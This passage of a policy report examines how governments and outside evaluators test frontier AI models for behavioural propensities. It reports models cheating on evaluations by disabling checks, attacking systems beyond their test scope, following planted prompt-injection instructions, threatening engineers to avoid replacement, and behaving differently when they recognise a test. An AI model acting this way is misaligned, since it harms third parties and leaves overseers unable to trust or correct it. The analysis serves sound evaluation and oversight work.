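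The list does not include loss of control, though the words "such as" leave room for it. After the summer of 2026, when models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies, it would be hard to argue that the risk isn't demonstrable. But the sentence covers only capabilities. The mandate mentions covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, so the centre is responsible for examining a hidden tendency in a Chinese model, but no one is expressly responsible for examining the same tendency in an American one. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it is unlikely to advocate rules like the EU's.

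### What developers provide and what the centre publishes

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes their main terms:

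- The centre can evaluate models before release and again afterwards.
- Developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.
- Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.

These terms suit capability tests, where testers want a model that won't refuse and where testers may need classified knowledge to judge its answers. The public summaries of the agreements do not mention reasoning traces or records of internal use, which matter more for propensity tests.

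They also do not mention loss of control or misalignment. This is weak evidence about what the centre does, because "risk evaluation" could cover almost anything and *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the administration has not disclosed the details of the agreements. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, one of the few outside sources on this testing, describes US and British government testing focused on CBRN risks, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities. Autonomy is relevant to loss of control, but the card describes it as a capability.

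By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but it has published only a small part of this work. Every model evaluation NIST has listed since the June 2025 reorganisation is of a Chinese model, with American models as the comparison. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but decided not to release it.

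There are good reasons to keep some results secret, because a detailed report on how a model helps with nerve agents could be dangerous. Secrecy is harder to justify for propensity results. Reporting only that a model disabled its monitor in 2% of ordinary tasks, for example, would help customers without helping an attacker much.

A bad test result has no automatic consequence. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the agreements are meant to support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". Voluntary improvements can work well. In 2025 the centre found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day. Developers clearly want to fix security flaws and usually can, but a tendency to cut corners may be harder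 to train out, and removing it might make the model less useful.

### Capability or propensity?

The table sorts the main measurements in the centre's published evaluations of Chinese models.

| Model | What the centre measured | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (2025) | Benchmarks in coding, hacking, science and mathematics | Behind the best US models | Capability |
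| DeepSeek R1-0528 | How often agents followed malicious instructions planted in their work | 12 times as often as US frontier models, on average | Propensity, under attack |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Compliance with openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94%, against 8% for US models | Propensity, under attack |
| The three DeepSeek models | Repeating misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many as US models | Propensity |
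| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Nine public benchmarks and an internal programming test | Combined into one capability ranking | Capability |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Writing exploits; attacking a simulated company network | 24%; step 11 of 32 on average | Capability |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | The same two tests | 32%; step 17 of 32 on average | Capability |
| Kimi K3 | Whether its safeguards prevented hacking work | They did not | Propensity to comply |

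The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation has the most behavioural results. To test for "agent hijacking", the evaluators gave an agent an ordinary job, such as sorting a user's email, and hid a malicious instruction in the material it had to read. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

Following a planted instruction is a propensity under the EU Code's broad definition, because the agent could have ignored the instruction and often did. It also matters for control, since an agent that follows an attacker's instructions is not reliably under its user's direction. But the harmful aim comes from the attacker, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave without an attack. A model that resisted every planted instruction might still sabotage its own replacement.

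Hijacking rates also depend heavily on the attack. In January 2025 the institute's staff designed new attacks that raised the success rate against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. The comparison between DeepSeek and US models is therefore more informative than either rate alone, provided the attacks suited all the models about equally well.

The evaluations from 2026 lean further towards capability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the software Chrome uses to run web code. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, whereas the strongest US models did so on about 20 of the 41. On a simulated network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack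 in one of ten attempts. The strongest US models reached, on average, step 28.5 of the attack's 32 steps.

The only behavioural finding in the Kimi K3 report is about safeguards. When the evaluators asked for help with hacking, the model tried to help. This matters for misuse, especially for a model anyone can download, but the model was following instructions.

Those network attacks could also have produced propensity evidence. UK AISI has found cheating by reading the transcripts of similar tests. The published assessment does not include a count of how often Kimi K3 attacked machines outside the permitted range, which would have been useful. NIST also lists an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

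### Models that cheat

The centre's closest work to UK AISI's unprompted behaviour tests is described in a post on its research blog, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Staff searched transcripts of the centre's own coding and hacking tests and found models taking shortcuts. Some looked up solutions to hacking challenges online. Others crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. In coding tests, models copied the fix from a newer version of the software, switched off checks or wrote code that worked only for the test.

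This cheating is evidence of propensity because nobody told the models to cheat, but the centre was mainly concerned with whether its scores were valid. When a model finds the answer online, the obvious remedy is to block the website and rerun the test, which corrects the score but doesn't change the model's tendency to cheat. UK AISI started from the same problem but also compared cheating between models and examined whether they admitted it, which is more useful for deciding how far to trust an agent.

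### Federal guidance on models that go beyond their task

On 16 October 2026 the centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It recommends ten voluntary practices to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance so far for the closed environments used to test models.

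The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

This definition fits loss-of-control behaviour better than SB 53's. It requires no death, injury or deception, and it applies during development and evaluation as well as ordinary use. It also covers more than hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and misuse of physical equipment.

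The definition also covers breaches of "implicit" policies. In UK AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often seemed to assume that it could do anything its instructions did not forbid. If it had attacked a real software project on that assumption, the definition would not have excluded the attack just because no instruction forbade it. UK AISI's July 2026 incident and the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly count. The case of Claude Opus 4.7 is less clear, because its operator had instructed it to attack a fictional company and it attacked a real one with the same name.

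The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover the hijacked DeepSeek agents. The agencies distinguish between a model that follows a planted instruction or has a deliberate backdoor and a model that oversteps by itself. The centre has published figures on the first problem for Chinese models. Apart from its work on cheating, it has published no comparable figures on the second problem for any model.

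The guidance is less clear about deliberate propensity tests. Under a literal reading of the guidance, a model that disables a fake monitor built by a tester has compromised a control during an evaluation. But the monitor protected nothing, and treating every such result as an incident would make the serious ones harder to notice. Severity scores could distinguish them, but the agencies list these scores as future work.

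Several of the practices bear directly on the incidents of the summer:

- Give the agent instructions that clearly state the scope of its task and any limits on it.
- Limit its network access, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible.
- Restrict communication between agents to intended channels.
- Watch for ways in which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.
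- Build the means to block or stop an agent quickly.
- Assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

The last item is a forecast about behaviour, and it explains the document's overall approach. A developer that assumes the worst about its agents and contains them accordingly doesn't need to know exactly how often they would overstep. This is sensible in a test environment, because containment works even against tendencies that nobody has discovered. It is less adequate once customers have the model, because they will give it real accounts and permissions, often with much looser controls.

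The agencies also recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators, notifying the government of incidents and sharing information publicly. Developers that did all this would build a record of how their models behave in real work, which might be better evidence than an artificial test. But the ten practices cover preventing, detecting and handling incidents, and do not include a method for measuring a propensity before release.

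NIST's other guidance from late 2026 divides in the same way. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, which covered harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as misuse and attacks. NIST plans to update its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and may produce new resources for model developers. By contrast, its new draft on evaluation methods, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns capability. NIST asks for comments by 22 February 2027 on how to measure "uplift", the improvement in what people can do with a model's help. A comparable federal draft on propensity tests would give developers and outside evaluators a common method, and the centre's work on cheating would be a natural starting point.

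### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, did not sign. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord followed a run of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments.

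Each company promises four layers of checks. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives them in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor the model during training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
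4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

Under the Accord's first layer, companies must monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". Monitoring alignment presumably involves looking at propensities, so this goes further than SB 53, whose required thresholds cover only capabilities. However, the Accord ties the monitoring to areas "like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and a company could read that list narrowly. A model quietly weakening its successor's safety training would not obviously fall within any of these areas.

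The outside auditor's job is to check the company's controls, not to test the model. An auditor could confirm that the company runs an alignment test before each release, that staff read the results and that the board hears about failures, without running any tests itself. It might notice if the company's test were too easy, but only if it had the expertise and was asked to judge the test's quality. A financial auditor's skills would be enough for some of this work but far from enough to judge the test. The Accord allows a company to choose an "evaluator" instead, so the company could hire a specialist group to test propensities directly, but it doesn't have to.

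In December the White House announced dates for these promises (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which was listed in September.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and say which technical controls it will introduce and when |
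| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene its committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises |

The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors may also have little to check at first, since the minimum standards are due a month after the hiring deadline. The companies write these standards themselves. If a company's standards limited how often its model may try to get around a control, the auditor could check the model against that limit. If the standards covered only network security, the auditor could give a favourable report on a model whose propensities nobody had measured.

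The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Public promises put some pressure on companies, particularly when six competitors make them together and the government names the dates. A company that hired nobody by 31 December would look bad, but it could easily avoid this by hiring someone and giving them a narrow job.

### Should outside testing be mandatory?

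In May 2026, *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that administration officials were considering an executive order to make government testing before release compulsory. By September, the administration preferred cooperation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

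Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). By contrast, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for a federal law that would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory for frontier developers, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training runs. Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading firms shape regulation to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller rivals.

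DeepLearning.AI had made this objection more fully in its May article. It argued that compulsory government tests would slow American developers but not foreign ones, and might help established companies hold back open-source competitors. It would prefer standard tests to emerge from the market.

The objection has some merit. Anthropic already employs large safety teams and works with outside testers, so a testing law would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer. A power to block training runs could do even more to protect whoever was ahead when it took effect. But of the parts of Amodei's plan, the objection applies least to outside testing, provided the law covers only the largest developers. A few weeks of external tests cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Self-regulation has this problem too, because under the Accord six of the leading companies meet regularly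 to draw up safety standards for their own industry.

The case for leaving tests to the market is also weaker for propensities than for capabilities. Customers will pay to learn which model writes the best code, and many companies publish that comparison. Customers have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model sabotages safety research or attacks a third party's software, because the harm falls largely on people who never bought the model.

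A law that required only "outside testing" could leave out propensities, since a developer might hire a firm to test only its model's knowledge of biology. Congress would have to name the behaviour it wanted tested or leave that choice to an agency with the relevant expertise. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies would probably do more, because the evaluators could examine what the models had done in months of real work.

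## How much a propensity test result can prove

A law that required outside tests of named behaviours would still need a standard for what counts as a good test. SB 53 and the White House Accord set no such standard, but Appendix 3.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does. It requires evaluations in the full risk assessment to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into three criteria. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed the same three for EU evaluations, along with a fourth.

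| Criterion | Meaning in the Code | What a propensity test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible within the test setting | Enough runs to find the behaviour, a grader that recognises it, and comparisons that isolate its cause |
| External validity | The result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Scenarios that resemble real use, and behaviour that doesn't depend on the model suspecting a test |
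| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Another team finds about the same rate of misbehaviour |

External validity is much harder to show for propensities than for capabilities. A model that breaks into a practice network will probably have that skill elsewhere too, but a model that leaves a practice project unharmed may still sabotage a real project if the two differ in a way that affects its behaviour.

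The Code suggests that developers can show external validity by documenting the test environment, its diversity and the ways it differs from the real world. Documenting these differences is useful but doesn't remove them, so a developer that relies on a propensity test to predict real behaviour should also have some evidence that the predictions are accurate.

Reproducibility conflicts with the need to keep scenarios out of future training data. The Code addresses this by letting developers release test data and code securely to the AI Office instead of publishing them. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to share enough for others to understand and trust a result. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the Canadian guidance also accepts "selective disclosure",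 in which evaluators withhold details that could enable misuse or contaminate later tests.

### Zero events in 297 runs

In April 2026 AISI found no unprompted sabotage by any of four Claude models in 297 scenarios. Suppose each model went through each scenario once and the runs were independent. If a model sabotages the work with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no sabotage in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n, or about 1% for each model's 297 runs.

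That bound leaves room for a lot of misbehaviour in a widely used model:

| True rate of misbehaviour | Chance of no event in 297 runs | Expected events in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 10 |

A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs would pass a test of about 300 runs roughly 97% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 100 incidents, which might be tolerable if the model skips spelling checks but not if it sabotages safety tests.

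These figures also hold only if the grader detects every case. If it detected only half, the upper bound would double to about 2%.

A propensity test gives stronger statistical evidence when it finds the behaviour it is looking for. In the version of the supply-chain test that OpenAI reported, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 60 of 499 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 9.5% to 15.2%, so a few hundred runs are enough to measure a common behaviour fairly well.

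But the interval covers only chance variation within one version of the test. UK AISI's finished, more realistic version gave 29%, about twice the top of the interval. Running the earlier version 5,000 times would have narrowed the interval, but the estimate still wouldn't have predicted the later result.

Small samples of transcripts can also miss rare behaviour. The Code requires Signatories to put at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in the Model Report. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, five random samples have only about a 10% chance of including an example. The AI Office can ask for additional random samples, and would usually need to do so to check a claim about rare behaviour.

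### Why 1,000 runs can be worth fewer than 100

Every run of a scenario has the same quirks. An ambiguous instruction might lead a model to misbehave in nearly every run, and an implausible file name might let the model recognize the test in nearly every run. A tester who runs the scenario again learns more about that scenario but little about others.

A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario. The correlation ρ measures how alike runs of the same scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (always the same). Suppose a tester runs ten scenarios 100 times each and ρ is 0.1. The 1,000 runs count as about 92 independent runs, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 0.3% to about 3.3%.

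A tester cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, because every run ended the same way, and so has to assume a value. The correction also matters for positive results. If the 499 Astra runs consisted of about five runs in each of 100 scenarios, with a ρ of 0.3, the interval would widen to roughly 8% to 17%.

UK AISI's 297 distinct scenarios are much better evidence than one scenario repeated 297 times, but they are not fully independent because they combine a limited set of research aims and methods. The July 2026 hacking test was an extreme case of this dependence, since all 122 runs used one challenge.

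No correction can account for situations that the tester never thought of. Suppose a model falsifies records only when two managers give it conflicting orders, and this happens in one real task out of 1,000. If no test scenario includes conflicting orders, even a million clean runs would provide no evidence about this behavior, so the diversity of scenarios often matters more than the number of runs.

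### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is less of a problem for capability tests than for propensity tests. In a capability test, the tester can tell the model that it is being tested and ask it to do its best. Knowing about the test doesn't make a hard problem easier, so the model's score still reflects its ability unless it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

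A propensity test measures what a model chooses to do, and that choice can change if the model knows it is being watched. A model that behaves well only in tests and one that behaves well everywhere could produce identical test transcripts. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that if a model's behaviour depends on information correlated with testing, a finite set of behavioural tests cannot identify whether it is aligned. The model may be scheming, or it may have learned different habits for prompts that look like tests, and the tests cannot distinguish these explanations.

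The strongest evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour comes from experiments that remove that awareness. In 2025, OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that models often referred to the test in their reasoning, and that removing this awareness reliably increased misbehaviour. Anthropic suppressed internal activity related to awareness in a model with near-zero rates of misbehaviour, and misbehaviour rose. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises both results but focuses on the opposite effect, in which models act misaligned because researchers seem to be looking for misalignment.

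Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. Steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards awareness of being tested cut its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, but suppressing that awareness left the score nearly unchanged. The model had mentioned testing in under 1% of its outputs, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) review other work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* and find that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested, though one study of open models found at most small effects.

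The effect therefore seems real but varies a lot between models and tests. Testers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount, so they have to measure it for each model.

### Silence about a test is weak evidence

Test awareness is difficult to measure. Developers usually count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning, but asking the model afterwards can give a different result. Donnelly and colleagues recount UK AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests far more often (45.5%, up from 12.5%), but it mentioned them spontaneously far less often (2.3%, down from 11.0%). If a developer had published only the spontaneous rate, test awareness would have appeared to be falling.

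Reading the model's internal activity could help, but the methods are not yet reliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found internal signals in six open models that partly separated test prompts from ordinary conversations. The signals barely correlated with whether a model mentioned a test in its output.

For a harder task, Donnelly's team trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then used three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity to predict, for each prompt, whether the symbol would appear. None consistently beat chance, even though the model relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Telling whether a model has recognised a particular test is evidently harder than separating two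 collections of prompts.

A propensity test can be useless if the model strongly suspects it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. That was probably the right decision, but the evaluator could make it only because the model stated its suspicion. If the model had suspected a test without saying so, the evaluator might have reported that it found no misalignment.

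### Eliciting a propensity without creating it

In a capability test, testers try to elicit the model's best performance. The highest rate they could elicit in a propensity test is often close to 100%, because a tester can usually get a model to lie by telling it to.

Less direct pressure can also produce misbehaviour. Suppose a tester tells a model to reach its goal "at all costs", gives it a file showing that an engineer plans to replace it, and leaves it no harmless way to stop the replacement. If the model then threatens the engineer, the tester has found a real weakness, but the prompt may have created most of the tendency the test was supposed to detect.

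Testers have a reason to add pressure, because misbehaviour is rare. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their tests and had to change the tests to produce some. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis. Suppose a researcher starts with a scenario that threatens to shut the model down, and adjusts it until the model misbehaves. The researcher then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. This does not establish that the model was protecting itself. The researcher had tuned everything else to work with the threat in place, so almost any change would probably have lowered the rate.

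*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of the same team, distinguishes this kind of research from red-teaming, which looks for bad behaviour. Red-teaming is a good way to show that safeguards can fail, but estimating a propensity requires scenarios chosen on some basis other than having made the model misbehave.

The Code requires tests to match expected use, which helps testers decide how much pressure is justified. If customers will give an agent impossible deadlines, a test with an impossible deadline is fair. The tester should also report results with and without the pressure, so readers can see how much of the behaviour depends on it.

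### How much does the situation matter?

Järviniemi's team built their study around such comparisons. They created 11 test environments, each giving a model an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, which means acting by itself in ways people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chooses which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and can hide a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a model reviewing security alerts can fail to report that an AI has copied itself to an outside system.

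The researchers then varied 12 factors independently and at random. They called six "strategic", because these should matter to a model pursuing a goal, and compared them with the other six. The study covered 628,653 samples from 23 models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers registered their questions in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

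They fitted a statistical model in which each factor adds to the log-odds of misbehaviour:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

Here p is the chance of misbehaviour, b is a baseline for the particular model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor. Under this formula, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds.

| Factor | What varied | Effect on misbehaviour |
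|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction (strategic) | Whether the model had a stated goal | Raised the odds about 1.5 times |
| Goal conflict (strategic) | Whether people in the scenario wanted something different | Raised the odds about 1.5 times, and more in more capable models |
| Oversight (strategic) | Whether people would apparently review the action | Less often large, and inconsistent in direction |
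| Efficacy (strategic) | Whether misbehaving would achieve its purpose | Small |
| Instruction against misalignment | Whether the prompt discouraged actions that people would disapprove of | Among the largest |
| Independence instruction | Whether the prompt encouraged the model to act alone or consult people | Among the largest |

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the variation that its 12 factors explained together, and for between 30% and 70% of it in most models. It concludes that misbehaviour in earlier demonstrations was partly genuine misalignment in those situations, but notes that a different choice of factors might have given a different split. Efficacy had little effect, which counts against these models carefully calculating consequences, though the cues about efficacy were often subtler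 than those about goals.

Some of the individual effects may be harmless. The most recent Claude models in the study reacted especially strongly to goal conflict in a scenario about buying computer chips, where the misbehaviour was failing to send an email the user had requested. Often the model had stopped to ask for clarification, which is reasonable when people disagree. Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledge that they tuned the environments to produce misbehaviour, and that some models visibly suspected a test. The study is therefore better evidence about what makes misbehaviour more or less likely than about how often it happens in real use.

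That distinction matters for any rule with a numerical limit. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of runs. If the tester adds a goal and a conflict to the test, and each multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 1.5, the rate rises to about 8.6%. Under a limit of 5%, the model would pass the original test but fail the modified one.

### International guidance leaves propensities out

An agreed method would reduce this problem, but governments have not yet produced one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes in nine countries and the EU, including UK AISI and the US centre. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it refocused on measurement. In February 2026 it published a list of consensus practices. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus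 Areas* describes them as practices for "measuring and evaluating AI capabilities". The network published its first full guidance in July.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for third-party evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests. It expressly excludes propensity evaluations, tests of agents, red-teaming and the interpretation of results. The Network may cover these later, but UK AISI's account of the July meeting names agentic capabilities as the priority for the next guidance and doesn't mention propensities.

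Much of the advice would still improve a propensity test. Evaluators should define exactly what they want to measure before they start, make the conditions as close to real use as practical, score every model's outputs in the same way, and check automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample. The guidance also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what is easy for a machine to score. In a propensity test, they might count how often a model accesses a forbidden file but ignore whether it gave its user a misleading account of its work.

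A footnote cites the Code's requirements for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements apply to propensity tests, but the detailed international guidance on how to meet them mainly covers capability tests.

### Are the results too unstable for rules?

A sceptic could reasonably argue that regulators shouldn't rely on these tests at all. Adding one sentence about scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's worst simulated attacks. *AgentMisalignment*, a set of tests for agents, found that the personality described in a model's instructions sometimes affected misbehaviour far more than the choice of model did. If wording matters this much, a developer who chose a favourable prompt could pass a test that an honest developer using a realistic prompt might fail.

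*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) uses evidence of evaluation awareness to argue that test results alone are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, and that it was more suspicious in scenarios such as resisting shutdown. Verma and Tkeshelashvili would keep testing before release but rely more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

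The objection that test results are unstable is convincing against a fixed pass mark, such as "no more than 1% sabotage", but much weaker against a duty to run the tests and disclose how they worked. An unstable result is still useful to someone who can see what changed it. If misbehaviour depends heavily on wording, for example, that is a warning to customers, who will word their instructions in many different ways.

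A difference between two models on the same test can be informative even if neither rate predicts real use, because the odd wording and unrealistic details are the same for both. The comparison still needs enough runs. UK AISI's study of cheating in hacking tests used 475 runs for each model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. If the runs were independent, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is probably real, but the gap between the two OpenAI models could easily be chance. Comparisons also fail if one model is better at recognising the test, as may have happened with Anthropic's newer models.

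More realistic scenarios help with part of the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged their rebuilt simulation less test-like than an ordinary Petri run 74% of the time, though the sensitive tasks still revealed that it was a test.

Continuation tests, which start with sabotage already under way, are harder to game in one respect. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a misaligned model could pass every time only by confessing to the sabotage planted in its history but never to its own, which would require telling the two apart reliably. The paper therefore measures whether models can notice planted text, since a model that can might defeat the test.

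**Monitoring after release.** Models are used far more often, and in more varied ways, after release than in tests. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses would appear about 100 times in a million, and a monitor that caught only one case in ten would still find about ten. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it was broadly deploying monitoring for misalignment. The Code's examples of monitoring include watching reasoning that is hidden from outsiders.

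Public reports are a poorer guide to how often models scheme, because people are more likely to post a strange conversation than a dull one. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes a March 2026 study by CLTR, a British think tank, that found nearly 700 cases related to scheming in over 180,000 transcripts from X. These figures can't be used to calculate a rate, but they do show that such behaviour occurs outside the laboratory.

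Monitoring finds misbehaviour only after it has happened, so it is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm. Staged release reduces the danger. If a developer first allows 30,000 closely monitored uses with limited permissions and sees no misbehaviour, it has roughly the same statistical bound on the misbehaviour rate as from 30,000 clean tests, but on real tasks. The developer would still have to consider whether the model would behave differently with wider permissions.

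A clear case of sabotage in a propensity test shows that the model will commit sabotage in at least one situation. The tester has to check that the prompt didn't ask for it, but a single clear case can justify further tests or tighter safeguards. A clean result supports a much weaker conclusion. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and the test would reveal that tendency half the time and never gives false alarms. A pass then lowers the chance to about 11%. If the model usually recognises the test, so that the test would reveal the tendency only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%.

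AISI called the absence of unprompted sabotage in its own tests encouraging, but wrote that this was not enough to conclude that the models would never undermine safety work in real conditions.

The Code allows the same approach, because its safety margin can reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose earlier tests missed something serious should therefore give its next clean result less weight. This applies to Anthropic after the incidents of summer 2026.

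## What developers' reports show about outside propensity testing

The weight a propensity result deserves also depends on who ran the test and what they could see. Company publications since the Code appeared show that outsiders run such tests, most visibly on OpenAI's models. But the companies decide which outsiders get access and for how long, and they often write up the results themselves.

### Outside tests at five developers

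In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, both flagship models. Anthropic also offers its Mythos models under the name Fable, with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table below uses evidence about each company as a whole, so it does not show what outsiders tested before a particular release. This evidence comes from a pilot in February and March 2026, in which METR assessed the risk of misalignment from AI agents that developers use internally. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's own report, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as participants.

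| Developer and subject | Outside tester | What it tested | Access and time | Who published the result | Framework behind the developer's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | METR | Capability: AI research and development | Not given in the card's summary | Anthropic, in summary | Its scaling policy and compliance framework |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | Propensity: attacks on outsiders | Simulated hacking challenges | UK AISI | Not applicable |
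| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Propensity: deception and sabotage | Three days, two of them with visible reasoning | OpenAI, in summary | Preparedness Framework |
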